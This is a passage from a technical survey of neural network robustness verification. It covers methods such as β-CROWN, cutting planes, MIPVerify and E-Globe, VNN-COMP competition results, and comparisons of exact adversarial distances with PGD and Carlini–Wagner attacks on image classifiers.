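A method that relaxes each ReLU separately can't give a tighter bound than Ehlers's linear program with neuron bounds that come from linear programs of the same kind. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also prove that the dual of the original problem, in which the ReLUs are still exact, has the same optimum as this linear program. In the running example, both optima are 3 − 3ε. The method of Xu and colleagues, now known as α-CROWN, can give a tighter bound than a linear program with loose neuron bounds, but not a tighter one than the linear program with the best neuron bounds.

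To measure the effect on ε*, Salman and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius each method could certify for ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, a PGD attack found adversarial examples at 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius, even when that radius came from solving the best linear program exactly. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained on the dual bound and between 1.5 and 2 for all the CIFAR-10 networks.

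Part of that gap may come from the attack, since its distance is only an upper bound on ε*. But comparison with the exact solver shows that the relaxation is also very loose. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, the exact solver proved that the error at radius 0.1 was at most 34.4%, while the best linear program proved only that it was at most 61.6%.

Splitting overcomes the barrier because a ReLU known to be on or off needs no triangle relaxation. In the running example, fixing the first two neurons was enough to reach the exact value, 3 − 2ε.

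### Multipliers for the split constraints

The verifier first runs α-CROWN on the whole region. If the bound is positive, the radius is safe. Otherwise the verifier splits an unstable ReLU into an "on" case and an "off" case and bounds each one. A plain backward pass gives loose bounds for these cases because it makes the ReLU linear but ignores the condition that defines the case.

Suppose the verifier splits on the third neuron of the running example at radius 1.2. In the "on" case, z3 ≥ 0, so x1 ≤ 0 and a3 = −x1. The upper lines still give a1 + a2 ≤ x1 + 2ε, so the margin is at least 3 − 2ε − 2x1. The plain pass minimises this over the whole square, including the half where x1 is positive, and gets 3 − 4ε = −1.8, which is worse than the −0.6 it gave before the split.

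Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by giving each split its own multiplier β ≥ 0. In the "on" case z3 is never negative, so subtracting β·z3 from the margin can only lower it, and a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. Since z3 = −x1, the expression to minimise becomes

3 − 2ε − (2 − β)x1,

whose lowest value over the square is 3 − 2ε − |2 − β|ε. With β = 2 this is 3 − 2ε = 0.6, and the verifier can discard the case. When a neuron is off, the method adds β·z instead of subtracting it.

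The multipliers add almost no computation. In the notation of the dual bound, a split neuron passes back s = r + β instead of r when it is on, and s = −β instead of 0 when it is off. The bound is valid for every β ≥ 0 and every slope α between 0 and 1, so the verifier runs a few gradient steps on both together and can stop at any time. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed neuron bounds, the best α and β give the exact value of the linear program with the split constraints included.

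The neuron bounds in deeper layers can have their own slopes and multipliers. A separate set for every neuron would mean too many parameters to optimise efficiently, so Wang and colleagues share one set among all the neurons in a layer.

Completeness also depends on the multipliers. If the search fixes all three neurons of the example as on, the margin is 3 − 3x1, and the plain pass returns −0.6 with no ReLU left to split. But the only input in this case is the origin, where the margin is 3. Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with plain passes can get stuck this way. Their verifier therefore calls a linear programming solver when the list of open cases reaches a limit, set at 12,000. With β-CROWN, a multiplier of 3 on the third neuron gives the exact value. If a case contains no inputs, the multipliers can raise the bound without limit, so the verifier can discard the case.

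### Choosing a ReLU and batching the cases

Splitting on the third neuron is a poor choice. It closes the "on" case but leaves the "off" case at −0.6, so the verifier still has to split on the other two neurons, and the search takes seven nodes instead of five.

BaBSR, a common branching rule, estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the bound and splits the one with the highest score. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses these scores to make a shortlist, computes quick bounds for each shortlisted split, and picks the split that improves the bound most.

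In each round, the verifier takes a batch of open cases from the list, chooses a ReLU to split in each, and bounds all the resulting cases in parallel. It discards those with positive bounds and returns the rest to the list. The lowest bound among the open cases holds for the whole region. The search ends when no case is left or when the verifier finds an adversarial input.

Xu and colleagues split 200 to 400 cases per round. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes β-CROWN as bounding thousands of cases at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) puts the number at tens of thousands for problems where the verifier splits the input region instead of the ReLUs.

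Wang and colleagues compared complete verifiers on three CIFAR-10 networks, using 100 images per network and a one-hour limit per query. The table gives average times, with the share of queries that timed out in brackets.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| α-CROWN, BaBSR | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
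| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 s (6%) | 118 s (3%) | 6.1 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

The figures in the first two rows come from earlier papers, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap. Most of the gain comes from processing more cases per second. β-CROWN processed about 5,000 times as many per second on the Base network as the verifier that solved linear programs, when both used the same rule for choosing splits.

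### Cutting planes

Another way past the barrier is to add constraints that involve several neurons. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that every real input satisfies but that removes part of the relaxed region. For the running example, a1 + a2 ≤ 2ε is one. It can enter the backward pass with a multiplier γ ≥ 0, in the same way as a split constraint. Adding γ(a1 + a2 − 2ε) to the margin can only lower it, and with γ = 1 the sum is

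3 − a1 − a2 + a3 + a1 + a2 − 2ε = 3 − 2ε + a3.

Since a3 is never negative, this proves the exact bound without splitting. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) extends bound propagation to general constraints of this type. The method, GCP-CROWN, is now part of α,β-CROWN, according to Ladner and colleagues.

Cuts and splits can be used together, but splitting alone has done well against methods that rely on multi-neuron constraints. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.3, Wang and colleagues' β-CROWN proved 70.5% of 200 images safe, at an average of 21 seconds each. PRIMA, a strong multi-neuron method, proved 44.5% at an average of 136 seconds each, and a semidefinite relaxation proved 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per image. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% could be safe. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network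 at radius 2/255, β-CROWN proved only 46.5% safe, against an upper limit of 65.0%, which left 18.5% of the images unresolved.

### Stronger mixed-integer encodings

Cuts can also strengthen the encoding that a MILP solver starts from. Anderson and colleagues derived the inequalities that Venus uses as ideal cuts. They also gave a fast way to find the inequality that the current relaxed solution violates most, so a solver can add them only as needed. Finding cuts this way still takes time, and Tsay and colleagues note that Venus added such cuts at fewer than 0.025% of nodes.

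Tsay and colleagues avoid most of this work by grouping each neuron's inputs beforehand. They sort the inputs by weight and group those with similar weights, because the total of a group with weights of 1 and 100 gives almost no information about the input with the small weight. This solved more problems than random grouping did.

One of their tests computed ε* in the l1 norm for a targeted change to the second most likely class. They first tightened the neuron bounds with linear programs, then gave Gurobi one hour per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved, with average times in brackets. Each network has two hidden layers.

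| MNIST network | Mean distance | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 neurons per layer | 6.51 | 52 (675 s) | 93 (151 s) | 89 (166 s) |
| 75 neurons per layer | 4.41 | 16 (547 s) | 37 (311 s) | 31 (424 s) |
| 100 neurons per layer | 2.73 | 7 (711 s) | 13 (573 s) | 10 (778 s) |

Tsay and colleagues report that only these small MNIST networks were manageable, because the perturbation size was unlimited. MIPVerify had handled over 100,000 ReLUs at a fixed radius, but here 200 were almost too many. The mean distances cover only the problems that all three encodings solved, so the larger networks may look less robust than they are if the solver mostly finished when an adversarial example was close.

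Adding groups tightens the relaxation but also makes each linear program larger, so more groups are not always better. In a fixed-radius test on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network, the solver finished 40 problems with the big-M encoding, 72 with two groups and 35 with four.

### Verifying similar inputs together

*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) presents BaVerLy, a tool built on MIPVerify that saves time by verifying several inputs in one query. BaVerLy groups inputs of the same class that activate similar sets of neurons, analyses each one separately up to an intermediate layer, and encodes the remaining layers once for the whole group. If the solver finds no adversarial example, every input in the group is safe. Otherwise, the solver identifies one suspect input, which BaVerLy checks separately while it continues with the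 others.

Joining the inputs at an intermediate layer is essential. When Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen enclosed them in one box at the input layer instead, they could prove at most two images safe in ten hours. BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in that set in 1.36 hours.

On sets of 100 images from one class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as running MIPVerify on each image. The largest speedup was 4.1 times, on a network with five layers of 100 neurons at radius 0.03, where the total time fell from 23.6 to 5.75 hours. The speedup was smaller, between 1.4 and 2.6 times, for the first 100 test images, which cover all ten classes.

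All the inputs in a group share one radius, but bisection for ε* soon leads to different radii for different inputs, so the groups shrink. A fixed series of increasing radii would suit the groups better, with each round testing only the inputs that were safe in the previous one.

### E-Globe: bounding the lowest margin from both sides

*E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the lowest margin at a fixed radius. In its notation, δ is the radius and ε is the largest gap allowed between the upper and lower bounds on that margin.

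β-CROWN supplies the lower bound. For the upper bound, E-Globe writes each unstable ReLU as z = p − q and a = p, where p and q are non-negative and their product is zero. This is exact, so any solution corresponds to a real input, up to a small numerical tolerance. A local solver finds a good solution but can't prove that it is the best. After each split, the solver restarts from its previous solution, which made it two to five times as fast in the example that Li and colleagues measured.

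On 100 CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.03, the local search's upper bounds were on average 0.003 from the true lowest margin, compared with 0.204 for PGD. For problems with more than about 120 on/off variables, a mixed-integer solver was typically a hundred times slower than the local search. That comparison covers only the upper bound, which can't prove a radius safe however close it is to the true margin. Li and colleagues tested the full method on one hard image, and its advantage over the mixed-integer solver depended on the accepted gap.

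E-Globe is classed as formally incomplete because it can stop while zero still lies between the two bounds. In the running example, an accepted gap of 0.1 could leave any radius between 1.45 and 1.55 undecided. On other networks, this range could be wider or narrower, depending on how quickly the lowest margin falls as the radius grows.

The algorithm printed in the paper also has an unsound step. It sets the lower bound for the whole region to the highest bound among the new cases, but it should use the lowest bound among all open cases. In the running example, radius 1.6 is unsafe, but the case with the first two neurons off has a bound of 3. On reaching that case, the printed algorithm would classify the radius as safe unless the local solver had already found a counterexample.

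### Larger radii without a proof

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) tightens the neuron bounds by sampling. The method runs random inputs from the region through the network, records the range of values at each neuron, and can widen that range by an estimate of what the samples missed. In the paper's two-input example, the lowest output is −33.0. CROWN gives a lower bound of −42, while the sampled ranges without widening give −34.4.

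The method reports radii up to 3.62 times as large as those of CROWN and its successors, with a stated confidence of at least 99%. A sampled range can miss rare values, so the reported radius can exceed ε* and is not a certified radius as defined here. A search can't use it as a true lower bound, but it may help to choose which radius to test next.

### From fixed-radius answers to ε*

A tool such as α,β-CROWN can find ε* by bisection. A single α-CROWN bound gives a certified radius as the lower end of the bracket, and an attack gives the upper end. If the tool returns an adversarial example, the distance to that example becomes the new upper end, which can be well below the radius just tested.

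A timeout leaves both ends of the search bracket unchanged. Timeouts are most likely near ε*, where the lowest margin is close to zero and a slightly loose bound is enough to leave a case undecided. In the running example, one pass settles every radius below 1.0, but radii between 1.0 and 1.5 need splits. For a hard image, the search may therefore end with a bracket instead of a single number, but both ends are still valid.

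Much of the work done at one radius can be reused at the next. What can be reused depends on whether the next radius is smaller or larger, because anything proved for all inputs in a region also holds in a smaller region inside it.

| Found at one radius | At a smaller radius | At a larger radius |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | Valid if it lies within the radius | Valid |
| Neuron bounds, stable ReLUs, cutting planes | Valid, but may be loose | Not valid |
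| Cases and rival classes already ruled out | Still ruled out | Must be checked again |
| The list of splits | Still covers every input | Still covers every input |
| Slopes α and multipliers β | Valid starting values | Valid starting values |

If the verifier finds a radius unsafe, the binary search moves to a smaller one, and the verifier can skip every case it has already ruled out. If the radius is safe, the search moves to a larger one, and the verifier has to recompute the neuron bounds. It can still start from the final cases of the previous branch-and-bound run, reuse their slopes and multipliers, and split further only where a bound is no longer positive.

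In the running example, the search at radius 1.2 ended with three cases: z2 off, z2 on with z1 off, and both on. The bound in each is 3 − 2ε, so these cases are enough to prove every radius below 1.5 safe without new splits. In a deeper network, the neuron bounds change with the radius in a more complicated way, and some cases from an earlier search usually need more splits as the radius approaches ε*.

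## How the methods compare, and which to choose

Some of these methods return the minimum adversarial distance ε*, some check whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius, and some return only a lower bound on ε*. The first table lists what each method returns and its result for the running example in the l∞ norm, where the true distance is 1.5.

| Method | What it returns | Norms | Activations | Running example |
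|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSVerify | Exact yes or no at one radius; ε* by bisection | l∞, l1 | ReLU | 1.5 |
| MIPVerify | ε* and a nearest adversarial example | l∞, l1, l2 | ReLU, maximum | 1.5 |
| Wong–Kolter dual | Lower bound on the margin at one radius | l∞, l1, l2 | ReLU | 6/7, or 1.0 with the best slopes |
| Fast-Lin | Certified radius, by binary search | l∞, l1, l2 | ReLU | 6/7 |
| Fast-Lip | Certified radius | l∞, l1, l2 | ReLU | 0.75 |
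| GPU branch and bound (α,β-CROWN) | Exact yes or no at one radius; ε* by bisection | mainly l∞ | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, max pooling and others | 1.5 |

Weng and colleagues introduced both Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip. Fast-Lin computes the same bound as the fixed-slope dual and searches for the largest radius at which that bound is positive. Fast-Lip uses Fast-Lin's neuron bounds to compute an upper limit on how fast the margin can change anywhere in the region, then divides the starting margin by that limit. In the example, a unit change in x1 can lower the margin by at most 3, and a unit change in x2 by at most 1. An l∞ change of ε therefore lowers it by at most 4ε, which gives a certified radius of 3/4. The estimate is low because it assumes the worst on/off pattern for each input separately. Interval arithmetic gives the same radius in this example.

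Liu and colleagues describe Fast-Lin as more scalable and Fast-Lip as better for l1 changes. In the running example, however, Fast-Lin certifies 1.2 in the l1 norm and Fast-Lip only 1.0.

The next table gives the main influences on running time and the largest networks that researchers have reported.

| Method | What drives the running time | Largest network reported |
|---|---|---|
| NSVerify | ReLUs, size of M, number of radii tested | 2,048 ReLUs |
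| MIPVerify | Unstable ReLUs, rival classes not ruled out, search radius | 107,496 ReLUs at a fixed radius; 1,024 for distances up to 15/255 |
| Wong–Kolter dual | Number of inputs and unstable neurons | Over 100,000 hidden neurons |
| Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip | Layers and neurons per layer | Over 10,000 neurons |
| GPU branch and bound | Number of splits, GPU memory | 138 million weights |

These are the largest sizes reported, and a method can fail on a much smaller network. The entry for GPU branch and bound is a number of weights, so it isn't comparable with the ReLU counts above it.

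### Exact distances: MIPVerify and Reluplex

When Tjeng and colleagues developed MIPVerify, the leading tool for exact distances was Reluplex. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, z for its input and a for its output, and first looks for values that satisfy only the linear constraints. If some a differs from max(z, 0), Reluplex changes either a or z to make them match. If the same ReLU keeps needing this correction, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with that ReLU on and one with it off.

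The running example is unsafe at radius 1.6. Reluplex might start at the origin with a1 = 3 and the other outputs at 0. The margin is zero, as the query requires, but z1 is 0, so a1 should be 0 too. Raising z1 to 3 repairs this ReLU and moves the input to, for example, (1.5, 1.5). All three ReLUs are now correct and the margin is still zero, so Reluplex has found an adversarial example without splitting. At a safe radius, no repair can produce an adversarial example, and the search has to rule out every case. With k undecided ReLUs, there can be 2^k cases.

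In Liu and colleagues' formulation, the linear constraints include the two lower sides of the triangle relaxation but not the upper one. MIPVerify's search starts from the whole triangle, which may explain part of its advantage.

Tjeng and colleagues compared MIPVerify with Reluplex on targeted minimum distances for MNIST images, using networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 neurons. MIPVerify ran every search to completion. In the l∞ norm, the only one with Reluplex times available, it was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. The Reluplex times came from Weng and colleagues' paper, so the two tools ran on different machines, but hardware alone could hardly account for a factor of 100.

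The same experiment compared the fast bounds from Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and two methods based on linear programs with the true distance. Averaged over 100 images, the best l∞ lower bound was less than half the true distance, and the gap was wider for the deeper network. The gap would probably be smaller on networks trained for verification, because these networks had ordinary training, which does not encourage stable ReLUs.

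Tjeng and colleagues did not run NSVerify because none of the four earlier verifiers based on mixed-integer programs had public code at the time. Instead, they imitated those verifiers by switching off parts of MIPVerify. Later evidence is indirect. NSVerify's successor, Venus, did better than both MIPVerify and NSVerify in separate fixed-radius tests.

Liu and colleagues compared the main methods by rewriting them in one programming language, Julia, and running them on 150 MNIST properties and one property of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Using one language removes some accidental differences, but these are teaching versions that leave out features that make the original tools fast. Their Reluplex splits on a violated ReLU constraint immediately instead of first trying to repair it. Their version of Ehlers's verifier checks for contradictions only after it has assigned a state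 to every ReLU, while the original checks partial assignments and can abandon a bad branch early. The measured times therefore reflect the basic algorithms more than the tools a user would install.

### The same networks under four methods

Salman and colleagues ran a PGD attack, the fixed-slope dual bound, the best linear program and MIPVerify on the same MNIST networks. MIPVerify, the exact solver, had an hour per image on a cluster of 1,000 machines. Every network in the table has two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. The attack gives a lower bound on the share of test images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within the radius, and the two relaxations give upper bounds.

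| Training | Radius | Attack: at least | Exact solver | Best linear program: at most | Dual bound: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| ordinary | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| adversarial | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| adversarial | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
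| adversarial | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| on the dual bound | 0.2 | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| on the dual bound | 0.4 | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

The three "ordinary" rows are for one network. The exact solver left about 3% of images undecided at radius 0.02 and 41% at 0.05. That is a poor result for 200 ReLUs and an hour per image, given that MIPVerify needed seconds per image on Wong and Kolter's much larger network. On the networks trained on the dual bound, the solver finished every image even at radius 0.4.

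The linear program is slow and hard to recommend as a middle option. On the ordinary network at 0.03, it lowered the limit from 76% to 66%, while the exact solver reached 49%. Salman and colleagues also tried solving only the last linear program exactly and taking the neuron bounds from the dual, but neither version came close to closing the gap. Extra computing time is probably better used for branching.

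Their experiment on distances supports the same conclusion, although it compared the certified radii with an attack's distance, not with ε* itself. Tjeng and colleagues made the comparison with exact distances and still found a factor of more than two, but only on tiny networks. So for an ordinarily trained network, ε* could plausibly be twice the certified radius from a fast bound.

### Current tools: VNN-COMP

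Most of the experiments above are from 2017 to 2020. For current tools, the best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, whose organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It gets nothing for a timeout and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

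Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the 2025 competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. It had 8 teams, one of which withdrew, and 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. They observe that the best tools seem to be converging on the same design, branch and bound with linear bounds on a GPU. The 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks, and the organisers presented its results in Lisbon in July. The table covers the regular tracks, where the highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. The last three columns are for 2026, which had 3,373 regular problems.

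| Tool | 2025 score | 2026 score | Properties proved | Counterexamples | Wrong or missing a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
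| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Vibecheck came within 3% of the winner in its first year. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It combines most of the techniques above, including optimised slopes, mixed-integer programs and branch and bound on a GPU.

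SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a PGD attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if none of them settles the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap arises because the competition's statistics count SuperSimple on only 17 benchmarks, and it also ran without a GPU. Still, the more elaborate tools gain most in proofs, which are necessary to raise the lower bound in a search for ε*.

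The entry with 138 million weights in the earlier table also comes from this competition and refers to VGG-16, an ImageNet image classifier. Each benchmark is worth at most 100 points, so α,β-CROWN's total of 2,344 over 24 benchmarks means that it scored on every one, including VGG-16. But some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only a single pixel, so this doesn't show that the tool can prove useful radii for whole images on such a network.

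All of this concerns properties with fixed input regions, so tools get no credit for certifying a radius just below the one in the question, and they are not scored on ε*. The benchmark problems also differ from the queries in a bisection. For the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the proposers removed images that plain CROWN could verify and kept only a small proportion with known adversarial examples, whereas a bisection includes easy queries far from ε* and increasingly hard ones close to it. The time limits averaged about 140 seconds per problem, so ten bisection steps under the same limit would take at most about 24 minutes per image, but several might time out.

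Ladner and colleagues describe a new benchmark with queries that even the winner, α,β-CROWN, could not solve in time. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six convolutional networks trained with recent methods for certified robustness, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. Two of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images and were tested at radius 2/255. For the standard one, α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of the images safe and timed out on 6.6%, so the network's adversarial accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For a wider version, it proved 60.3% safe and timed out on 14.3%, which gives a range of 60.3% to 74.6%. The wider network may therefore be more robust, even though fewer of its images were proved safe.

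Another benchmark uses a generator, ReluSplitter, that rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable while every input still produces the same output. The original and rewritten networks have the same ε*, but the rewritten one is harder to verify, so difficulty depends on more than the function a network computes.

### Tools that solve different problems

A ranking by total score can hide that two tools solve different problems. Suppose one verifier solves 80 problems out of 100 and another solves 78, with 60 in common. Together they solve 98, so the second tool adds 18 despite its lower score. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a study by König and colleagues, measures this addition, called the marginal contribution. It also uses the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every possible order of adding the tools to a set.

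König and colleagues found that the top verifiers complemented each other strongly and that none consistently outperformed the rest. The same was true in the 2022 competition, where the verifiers nnenum and PeregriNN were both competitive in the category for fully connected networks, and each solved many problems that the other did not.

It's unclear how far this still holds. In 2025, when the organisers allowed a small rounding tolerance in checking counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored 1,600 out of 1,600, which means no tool beat it on any regular benchmark. But benchmark totals don't show which problems each tool solved, so a second tool might still settle some of the problems on which α,β-CROWN timed out.

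In an older result on the MNIST network trained on a semidefinite bound, MIPVerify lowered the proved limit on the error from 34.77% to 30.81%. Tjeng and colleagues note that the semidefinite verifier certified 372 images on which MIPVerify had run out of time. Those images are 3.72% of the test set, so using both tools lowers the limit further, to 27.09%.

### Cascades

The usual way to combine verifiers is a cascade, which runs quick methods first and passes only the unresolved inputs to slower ones. (Wong and colleagues' cascade was instead a series of classifiers.) SuperSimple is a short cascade of verifiers. NNV uses a longer one, which first searches sample inputs for a counterexample, then tries a loose relaxation, then a tighter one, and finally an exact method if feasible.

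At a fixed radius, running the dual bound and PGD first can greatly reduce the number of images that need an exact solver. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST network at radius 0.1, only 171 of the 10,000 images (1.7%) remain. The reduction depends on how the network was trained. On Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained network at the same radius, 55% of the images remain.

Running the quick methods first saves few exact queries when computing a single minimum distance. Narrowing a bracket of 0 to 3 to a width of 0.001 takes twelve exact queries. In the running example, a dual bound with the best slopes raises the lower end to 1.0, and an attack that finds (2, 0) lowers the upper end to 2. The remaining bracket takes ten queries, because each halving of the starting bracket saves one. The saved queries also tend to be easy ones, far from ε*. The better reason to run the quick methods first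 is that they leave a valid bracket if the exact tool times out.

### A procedure for choosing

The steps below start with the quickest, since an early answer can make the rest unnecessary. The numerical thresholds are rough because the experiments above cover few kinds of network.

1. Decide whether a lower bound is enough. If the aim is to guarantee that no change smaller than 0.03 alters the classification, run α-CROWN at radius 0.03 and stop if it succeeds. Without a GPU, Fast-Lin or the dual bound will do. Success is likely on a network trained for such bounds. On other networks a failure means little, so continue with an exact method.

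2. Fix the norm. All the methods handle l∞. For exact l1 or l2 distances, MIPVerify is the natural choice, though l2 requires a suitable solver, such as Gurobi. A certified l∞ radius can also serve as a fallback, since it is valid in the other two norms, though it may be far below the l1 or l2 distance.

3. Run a strong attack, ideally from several starting points. Its distance is the upper end of the bracket and a safe cap for MIPVerify. Make sure that the attack and the verifier consider the same rival classes.

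4. Count the unstable ReLUs at the attack's distance, not at the radius used in training. With fewer than about a hundred, try MIPVerify with the cap, since one run can return both the distance and the perturbation. With several hundred, the outcome depends heavily on the network, so time MIPVerify on ten images before committing to it. With thousands, use α,β-CROWN and bisection, unless most of the rival classes are easy to rule out.

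5. If the network has only a handful of input coordinates, as in the collision-avoidance system, choose a tool that can split the input region.

6. Check what the tool requires. α,β-CROWN is designed for a GPU and needs a Gurobi licence for some problems. MIPVerify can run without Gurobi, but probably more slowly. NNV and CORA need MATLAB. NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning, which is convenient, but its 94 wrong or incomplete answers in 2026 are a reason to confirm its results with a second tool.

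7. For a large set of images, consider whether every ε* is necessary. Adversarial accuracy at three or four radii is often enough to compare two networks, and a cascade computes it efficiently. If the average distance matters, choose a random sample of images in advance and compute exact distances for those. Keep the images that time out, with their brackets. Dropping them would bias the average toward images that are easy to verify.

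8. Set the stopping rule before starting. To compare two networks on an image, stop once their brackets no longer overlap. For images stored with 256 levels per colour channel, pixel values change in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. Once both ends of an l∞ bracket lie strictly between two neighbouring multiples of 1/255, further precision cannot increase the number of steps that the verifier can certify.

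If a query near ε* times out, it is better to test a radius closer to one end of the bracket before raising the time limit. Such a query is usually easier, and an answer still narrows the bracket. If that query also times out, the time limit can be doubled once. If the bracket still doesn't narrow, the result to report is both ends and the time spent.

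## What exact distances reveal about attacks and defences

Once a complete verifier has computed ε*, researchers can measure how much an attack's perturbation exceeds it and check whether a defence has really pushed adversarial examples farther away. Almost all the evidence comes from small image classifiers, mostly for MNIST, because exact distances take too long to compute for larger networks.

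### Vulnerable images that PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and MIPVerify on the 10,000 MNIST test images. The table shows four networks with Wong and Kolter's convolutional design, each trained on the dual bound and tested at its training radius. The error rates include images that the network misclassifies even when they are unaltered. The last column excludes those images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images that PGD missed.

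| Radius | Test error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At radius 0.4, PGD missed 976 images. MIPVerify found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had found one.

PGD takes small steps from a random starting point in the region. Some starting points lead to an adversarial example, but others lead to a point where no small step helps, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the region. With one random start, the chance of success is the fraction of the region from which PGD reaches an adversarial example.

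That share tends to be small when ε* is just below the radius, because adversarial inputs then fill little of the region. In the running example, they make up about 31% of the square at radius 3 but only about 3% at radius 1.6. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by exact distance and found the same pattern in PGD's success rate, which was very high at small distances and dropped sharply as the distance approached the tested radius. At the same distance, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger radii.

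The running example is easy for PGD, which reaches the right-hand edge of the square from almost any starting point. The exception is x0 itself, where all three neurons receive exactly 0. Standard software takes the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 0, so the gradient at x0 is zero and the attack never moves. Without a random start, PGD would find no adversarial example at any radius.

PGD underestimates the exact error by different amounts on different networks, which can distort comparisons. At radius 0.3, a larger network with the same kind of training had an error of 19.70% under PGD, 3 percentage points lower than the smaller network in the table. Its exact error was between 24.12% and 24.19%, only about 1.6 points lower. Tjeng and colleagues also warn that someone could make a network look robust by training it so that many of its adversarial examples lie just inside the tested radius. Running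 PGD from more random starts would probably find some of the examples it missed.

### How far attacks overshoot

An attack can also search for the nearest adversarial example rather than any within a given radius. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested how close one such attack, the Carlini–Wagner attack, comes to the true minimum distance. It uses gradient descent to minimise the distance plus a penalty that applies until the input reaches the target class.

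They targeted all nine wrong classes for each of ten MNIST images, which gave 90 searches per network and norm. The networks were tiny, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. In each search, the attack supplied an upper bound on the minimal distance, and Reluplex then narrowed the range by binary search until it was less than 0.001 wide. Many searches timed out, and the table covers only those that finished. Its last column is the mean of the percentage improvements from the individual searches.

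| Training and norm | Finished | Attack's mean distance | Proved minimum | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, l∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| adversarial, l∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| ordinary, l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| adversarial, l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The l1 searches took longer partly because the encoding needed an extra ReLU for each of the 784 pixels. Six finished searches are too few to support a conclusion about the ordinary network under l1.

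Some misses were much larger than average. In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% below the attack's, and the misses clustered by image. For one image of a 9, the true distances were between 21% and 47% shorter than the attack's. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example and settled in a worse local minimum. A small initial step in the right direction fixed this, but finding that direction required knowing the exact answer. Small random steps did not help much.

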